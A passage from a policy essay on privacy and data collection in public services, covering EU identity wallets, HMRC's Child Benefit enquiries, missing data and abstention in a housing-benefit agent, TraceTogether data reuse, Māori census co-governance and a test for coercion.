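A 2024 law requires every EU country to offer its residents a digital identity wallet, a phone app for storing credentials, by 24 December 2026. Using it is optional. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reports that only three of the 27 countries had delivered one by mid-September. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that a Latvian official said on 2 December that practically no country would meet the deadline, and that the European Commission was still working out how to certify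 the wallets. He expects the launch in the first half of 2027. He may not have counted apps that countries had released before certification.

The wallets are meant to let people share single facts, but the main criticism is that the basic design uses ordinary signatures, which make people traceable. The law calls for techniques that prevent different uses of a wallet from being linked, and some cryptographers argue that the design does not meet this requirement. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi and nine other groups said the wallet was not yet fit to protect its users' rights. In EDRi's *The eID Wallet still doesn’t deserve your full trust* (2026), they asked for rules to stop services from tracking people, forcing them to share sensitive data, or demanding their legal identity when the law doesn't require it. Cryptography cannot solve the last problem, because customers will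 usually give their full name to a shop that refuses to serve them without it.

Phone hardware partly explains the design. Partisia, a company that sells privacy technology, explains in *A cryptographer's feedback on the European Digital Identity Framework* that the secure chips in phones can make ordinary signatures but not the proofs that some anonymous credentials need. Without a chip to hold the credential's secret, a user could copy her credential and let friends use it to pass as adults.

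This obstacle is probably not permanent. In 2024 Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat, then at Google, published a way to prove in zero knowledge that a person holds an ordinary signature, which would work with existing chips. Google released software for it the following year. Bormann and Lehmann (2026) also point to extensive research that standards could build on in *SoK*, a survey of anonymous credentials for identity wallets. But passport offices, phone makers and shops have already invested in formats that allow tracking, and the longer they use them, the more expensive it will be to switch.

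### Accurate statistics about a group

All these methods protect individuals from exposure, but they do not protect a group from someone who uses accurate statistics against it. The wartime map of Amsterdam showed one dot for every ten Jews and no names. Adding or removing one or two people in each neighbourhood would hardly have changed it.

In 2002 and 2003, again without breaching confidentiality law, the Census Bureau gave homeland security officials tables showing how many people of Arab ancestry lived in particular places, some broken down by postcode. Differential privacy would have allowed such tables, because its purpose is to keep facts about large groups accurate. If officials might use a count of a minority to decide where to send the police, the only technical protection is not to collect or publish it, but then the minority would have no figures to prove discrimination.

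### Do promises of privacy raise response?

Even good privacy protection won't bring people back into the data unless they believe it works. Most of the evidence on privacy promises is old, and the effects are small. In an experiment that the US National Research Council published in 1979, interviewers promised some people that their answers would stay confidential forever and warned others that the government might share them with other agencies and the public. About 1.8% of the first group refused, compared with 2.8% of the second.

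Eleanor Singer and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 1995 and found that assurances of confidentiality raised response when the questions were sensitive but made little difference otherwise. But in experiments that Singer published with two German colleagues in 1992, people who read a more elaborate promise expected more sensitive questions and were less willing to take part. A short, specific promise is probably better than a long one.

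There is less evidence on differential privacy. Rachel Cummings and colleagues surveyed 2,424 people in 2021 and found that respondents were more willing to share data when they thought a leak was less likely. But companies' and agencies' descriptions of differential privacy often misled respondents about which leaks it prevents. The survey also measured what people said they would do, which was a poor guide to behaviour in the case of the citizenship question.

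None of this shows how to persuade people who have a serious reason to be afraid. The US tax office broke a long-standing policy of not sharing immigrants' addresses, and the ban on noise shows that a government can also withdraw a technical protection from future releases. Warner's spinner is safer in this respect, because a tenant who uses it never gives anyone her true answer. But when Dutch people who had committed benefit fraud were questioned with a similar method, about half denied it.

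## How should a system treat people it cannot read?

Some people will stay out of the records no matter how well an institution protects their privacy, so the housing agent will have to handle claimants with incomplete files. Several design rules can reduce the harm to these claimants, though each has drawbacks.

### Treat a blank as unknown

A blank field should not count as a sign that a person needs nothing or has something to hide. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, broke this rule in 2025 when it looked for people who had moved abroad but still claimed Child Benefit. The Home Office matched claimants against airline passenger data and told HMRC which ones seemed to have left the country without coming back. HMRC immediately stopped their payments and asked them to prove they lived in the UK.

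HMRC opened 23,794 of these enquiries between August and October, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Many of the missing return journeys had an innocent explanation. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who flew to Italy and came home through Dublin. The UK does not check passports at the Irish land border, so the Home Office had no record of her return. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that another family's child had a seizure at the departure gate.

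The auditors estimate that HMRC confirmed 38% of the people it investigated as ineligible, and either confirmed another 59% as eligible or dropped them after checking payroll records. The 38% may include some eligible families who never sent back the form, since HMRC apparently stopped paying people who did not reply. HMRC had earlier reported restoring payments in over 70% of the first cases, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*.

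A missing return record was therefore a good reason to ask a question but not to stop a payment. HMRC could also have checked payroll records before contacting anyone, as it had in a 2024 pilot, where this removed 12% of the matches. In 2025 it moved the check to the end of the process because it thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff it was using. When it resumed new enquiries in March 2026, it restored the early check and gave people a month to reply before suspending payments.

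Software can make the same mistake less visibly. Many models need a value in every field, so developers fill in the blanks. Suppose 900 of 1,000 tenants report their rent, which averages £600 a month. The other 100 leave the question blank but pay £800 on average.

| What the developer does with the 100 blanks | Result |
|---|---|
| Enters zero | The agent treats them as paying no rent and needing no help |
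| Enters the average of £600 | It underestimates their rent by £200 on average |
| Deletes their rows | It learns nothing about them, and puts the average rent at £600 instead of £620 |
| Adds a category called "missing" | It treats them like past claimants who left the question blank |

*Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) warns that dropping or altering rows with missing data can make a system less fair, because the gaps often follow a pattern. Standard fairness methods may not solve the problem if a developer applies them after filling in the missing values. In *Fairness without Imputation*, Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2021) treated "missing" as a value and trained the model to limit unfairness at the same time. This worked better than the usual methods on several real datasets.

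But the "missing" category can turn a blank into grounds for suspicion. If officers investigated tenants with blanks more often than others in the past, they will have found more fraud among them, and the agent will learn that a blank predicts fraud. A developer can check for this by deleting one answer from a complete file and seeing whether the fraud score rises.

Filling in blanks is much less risky in statistics, because an estimate that goes only into a total doesn't stop anybody's payments. Stats NZ's *Data sources and imputation for Māori descent in the 2023 Census* puts the interim response rate for people of Māori descent at 77.0%, compared with 88.3% for the whole population, so New Zealand's statistics agency has to estimate many missing answers.

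When deciding one tenant's award, the agent can instead calculate it twice, using the lowest and highest plausible rent. If a cap makes the award the same either way, the agent doesn't need her answer. If the two awards differ, it should ask her or pass the case on.

### Abstain when the answer is uncertain

Abstention means a system declines to decide a case and passes it on, usually to a person. The basic rule for when to do this comes from C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on machine recognition. Researchers still cite these papers, for example in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025).

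Suppose a wrong decision costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and abstaining costs c. If the system's confidence in its best answer is p, deciding will cost 1 − p on average. It should therefore decide only when:

p ≥ 1 − c

With c = 0.1, the agent needs to be at least 90% confident to decide. If it is 70% confident, deciding carries an expected penalty of 0.3 and abstaining a penalty of 0.1, so the agent sends the case to an officer. When there are only two answers, confidence in the more likely one is never below 50%, so an agent with c above 0.5 would never abstain.

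This version treats all errors alike, but a tenant who is wrongly refused may be evicted, whereas the council loses some money if it wrongly pays her. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong refusal, 0.2 for a wrong award and still 0.1 for abstaining. If q is the probability that she qualifies, the expected penalty is q for refusing and 0.2 × (1 − q) for awarding. The agent should then refuse if q is below 10%, award if it is above 50%, and otherwise abstain.

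The penalty for abstaining, c, can also differ from case to case, as in the version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). Waiting for an officer is harmful for a tenant who faces eviction next week. If c is 0.4 for her and both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold falls to 60% and the agent should decide the 70% case itself. Alternatively, the council could pay her provisionally while an officer looks at the claim, which would make waiting much less harmful for her.

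The bigger weakness is that the rule relies on the system estimating its confidence accurately. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are significantly wrong. They are especially likely to be wrong for people who have stayed out of the data. An agent trained on tenants with written agreements might be 95% confident about a tenant who pays cash, yet be right about only 70% of tenants like her, and it would never send her case to an officer. The council should therefore have officers check a random sample of confident decisions, and set the agent to abstain whenever an important field is blank and different plausible answers would lead to different awards.

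### When the human route is a slow lane

Abstention could in effect penalize refusal, because a tenant who withholds a record may have to wait longer for a decision. HMRC's experience makes this objection hard to dismiss. The National Audit Office reports that staff, not an automated system, decided to suspend each payment, yet people still had great difficulty getting their money back. Those who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, while others received a six-page letter. Some claimants said they had to send large volumes of bank statements or medical records.

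A council can check whether its human route has become slower than its automated one by measuring how long people wait, how many of them it approves, and how many extra documents officers demand. HMRC could say it had finished 76% of the enquiries into eligible claims by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, but it could not say how long it took on average to restore a payment.

Officers receive harder cases, so a lower approval rate doesn't prove that they are unfair. To find out, the council could also send them a random 2% of ordinary claims. If officers approve fewer of these than the agent does, or ask for more documents, the human route is harsher for the same kind of claim. The council should also count people who refused to supply a record separately from those who didn't have one, because officers may treat the two groups differently.

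Making it easier for people to confirm their eligibility can also let ineligible people through. In autumn 2025 HMRC began letting people confirm by telephone, without further documents, that they lived in the UK. HMRC thinks this is why it found a smaller share of people ineligible than the 54% in the pilot. If so, some people who had emigrated probably kept their payments.

Provisional payments have a similar drawback, since some tenants will turn out not to qualify and will owe money they have already spent. But they give the council a reason to decide quickly, because without them it saves money for as long as a tenant waits.

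### A route that doesn't need a computer

In 2024 Brussels adopted a law to put its public services online. It required offices to keep serving people at a counter, by telephone and by post, but let them offer alternatives instead or skip measures that would be a disproportionate burden. Charities and two trade unions went to court because they feared offices would use these exceptions to go fully digital. Almost 40% of Brussels residents have difficulty with digital systems, according to The Brussels Times' *Digitalisation of Brussels public services fuels fears of citizens' exclusion*.

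The Belgian Constitutional Court's *Arrêt 126/2025* (2025) rejected the groups' challenge but interpreted the exceptions so narrowly that they got much of what they wanted. An office may replace its counter, telephone or postal service only with another non-digital service, such as travelling visits, that is at least as good. This applies even to an office that claims a disproportionate burden.

It is less clear who will make offices comply. In the Belgian Constitutional Court's *Arrest nr. 126/2025* (2025, Dutch text), the groups complain that residents can report an office but that a report can lead only to recommendations. Belgium's federal government plans a weaker rule for its own offices, requiring at least one free non-digital channel, according to The Brussels Times' *Citizens must also be able to physically contact government, says Minister*. An office might satisfy that rule with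 only a telephone line, which a deaf claimant could not use.

French experience suggests that a favourable ruling may not change much in practice. In June 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the government could require foreigners to apply online for residence permits only if it helped those who struggled and offered another route to those who still could not apply. In December 2024 the rights ombudsman reported that the online system was still causing massive violations of users' rights.

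Applying at a counter doesn't keep a tenant out of the database, because the clerk usually types the answers into the same system. It helps a tenant who can't use a computer, but not one who is afraid of being recorded. For her, the clerk could read the tenancy agreement, enter only the rent and hand the document back. The council might also accept a statement from a doctor or social worker who knows where she lives. The council still has to record that it paid her, so no way of claiming a benefit can be entirely free of records.

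Singapore's contact-tracing programme, TraceTogether, shows the same distinction. People who did not want to use the phone app could carry a small token instead, but the token recorded the same kind of contacts. In *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools*, Huang, Tay and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,097 people at a Singapore hospital. Among those willing to take part in the programme, 68% of women over 50 preferred the token, compared with 32% of younger women.

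### Bar other agencies from reusing the data

Singapore's government had assured people that it would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*. On 4 January 2021 the Ministry of Home Affairs told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The next day Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, confirmed that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) applied to it. "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier," he said, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021).

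The government admitted its error that week and brought in a law in February. According to *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, the law limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, such as murder, terrorism and kidnapping, regardless of any other law. Officials who misused the data could face a fine of S$20,000 and two years in prison. Agencies also had to delete the data after the pandemic.

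Participation kept rising, from 78% in early January to about 92% of people over the age of six by the end of April, according to *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan, 2021). Only 1,155 people had asked to leave. Mothership (2021) reports that in the month after the news broke, 350 people asked the government to delete their data, while more than 390,000 joined.

People increasingly needed TraceTogether to go about their lives, so these enrolment figures don't show that they forgave the broken assurance. The government had announced in autumn 2020 that people would have to use it to check in at public venues. From 17 May 2021 it was almost the only way to check in at shopping malls, workplaces and schools, according to MDDI's *TraceTogether-Only SafeEntry Brought Forward To 17 May 2021* (2021). In the hospital survey, the average sentiment score of people's comments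 about contact-tracing technology was lowest in January 2021. The enrolment figures also don't show how many people left the token at home or turned off Bluetooth.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2024) surveyed 674 users for *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community* and found that those who trusted the government more had fewer privacy concerns. Their 12 interviews suggested that worries about other uses of the data depended most on whether people thought the government was open about its actions.

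The new restrictions seem to have held. MHA said in September 2021 that the police had not accessed any contact-tracing data for investigations since February. According to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), by February 2024 the government had deleted all the data except that from one murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction.

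A designer who wants people to trust a ban on reusing their data should put the ban into law before collecting any, and make it override the general powers of the police. Publishing each request for access would help people check that officials are complying. A legislature can still change the law, and Singapore's Parliament used an urgent procedure that lets it pass a bill in a single sitting. Routine deletion gives firmer protection. TraceTogether devices erased their contact records after 25 days, so officials could not have recovered older records from them even under a new law.

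A total bar would also prevent some valuable reuse. Without the Home Office's travel data, HMRC would have missed many people who really had emigrated. HMRC estimates that the first round of enquiries saved £60 million.

If a government does allow an exception, it should control what the receiving agency does with the data as well as the transfer. The board that reviewed HMRC's plans was mainly responsible for checking that the sharing was lawful and secure, and HMRC did not have to tell it about moving the payroll check. The Home Office's search had also expanded to cover the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC discovered it only after the enquiries had begun.

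### Share control with the people counted

Māori, New Zealand's Indigenous people, have long had low census response rates. For the 2023 census, Stats NZ let iwi (Māori tribes) manage collection in three areas. *Report of the Statutory Review of New Zealand's 2023 Census* (Jack and Bowlby, 2024) gives the results.

| People of Māori descent | Response in 2018 | Response in 2023 | Change in points |
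|---|---|---|---|
| Te Whānau-ā-Apanui | 63.5% | 79.0% | +15.5 |
| Toitū Tairāwhiti | 70.6% | 80.1% | +9.5 |
| Ōhua | 69.1% | 69.6% | +0.5 |
| Whole country | 73.4% | 76.7% | +3.3 |

The 2023 figures are interim. According to Waatea News' *Iwi bring the numbers to Census* (2023), iwi leaders gave a much higher figure for Te Whānau-ā-Apanui, 92%, perhaps because they measured response differently.

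Two of the three areas improved much more than the country as a whole, even though a cyclone hit both during the count. Ōhua, which suffered floods as well as the cyclone, did worse than the national trend. These results are encouraging but not proof, because Stats NZ did not choose the areas at random. The areas also received more face-to-face help than most, at NZ$40 a head compared with NZ$13 nationally, so extra money may explain part of the gain. Jack and Bowlby doubt the country could afford to run the pilot everywhere in the same form.

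Rahui Papa, a spokesperson for the programme, told Waatea News that people trusted collectors from their own community. Using them probably works for most people, but someone hiding an extra lodger or a relationship may prefer to tell a stranger. Communities that help collect data need strict confidentiality rules too, and people should be able to send their form directly to the statistics office.

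The iwi also had less control than the word "led" suggests, because when the iwi joined in August 2022, Stats NZ had already made the main design decisions. The reviewers concluded that this did not fit well with the idea of partnership. In Auckland, a Māori organisation that collected forms from 29,426 people complained that a Stats NZ letter threatening fines had not helped.

Advocates of Indigenous data governance want more than a role in collecting data. The best-known statement of their position is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. Under these principles, data about a people should benefit them, and they should have a say in what others collect and how it is used. Those who hold the data are responsible for showing how it helps the community, and should consider the community's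 wellbeing at every stage.

New Zealand has put some of this into practice. Under an agreement between Stats NZ and a group of iwi leaders, Māori data from the 2023 census appeared on Te Whata, a platform that iwi designed and run. RNZ (2024) reports that this was the first release of census data on a platform the government did not own.

Collective control lets a community object to an accurate table that others might use against it, even if the table identifies nobody. Privacy methods don't address that danger. But a community's leaders may not speak for all its members, so those who disagree still need an individual right to refuse. Tenants rarely have institutions like iwi to represent them, but a council could give an elected tenants' panel the power to reject a question or a new use of the answers, as long as it involves the panel before settling the design.

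### A test for coercion

Coercion means penalizing a person for refusing, or withholding something they are otherwise entitled to. Designers can look for it by asking what a person loses by refusing, who decides what happens next, and whether the person can return later on the same terms.

| System | What does a person lose by saying no? | Who decides? | Can they return later? |
|---|---|---|---|
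| HMRC's enquiries in 2025 | Child Benefit | HMRC staff | Yes, after proving where they live |
| TraceTogether from May 2021 | Entry to many workplaces, schools and shops | The government | Yes, by collecting a token |
| Brussels online services | Little, if the alternative is as good | The resident | Yes, and they can withdraw consent to online contact at any time |
| New Zealand's 2023 census | Possibly a fine | The state | Until collection closed |

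The first three rows show why the test needs all its questions. People could return to TraceTogether easily, but it was still coercive because they needed it to enter ordinary places. In Brussels, the loss is small only if the counter is open and the queue is no longer than the wait online.

The answers also depend on who is refusing. A two-week delay may inconvenience a tenant with savings but may lead to eviction for one without, so a designer should apply the test to the person with the most to lose. The test should also cover people who would like to say yes but can't, such as the widow in Jharkhand whose fingerprints have worn away.

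Suppose the housing agent asks a tenant for continuous access to her bank account. The request is not coercive if she can refuse, show an officer two bank statements instead, and get her money on the same day as everyone else. If refusing closes her claim, the request is coercive, even if the form calls the access optional. If the officer takes a month longer, the council has penalized her for refusing, even if it didn't mean to.
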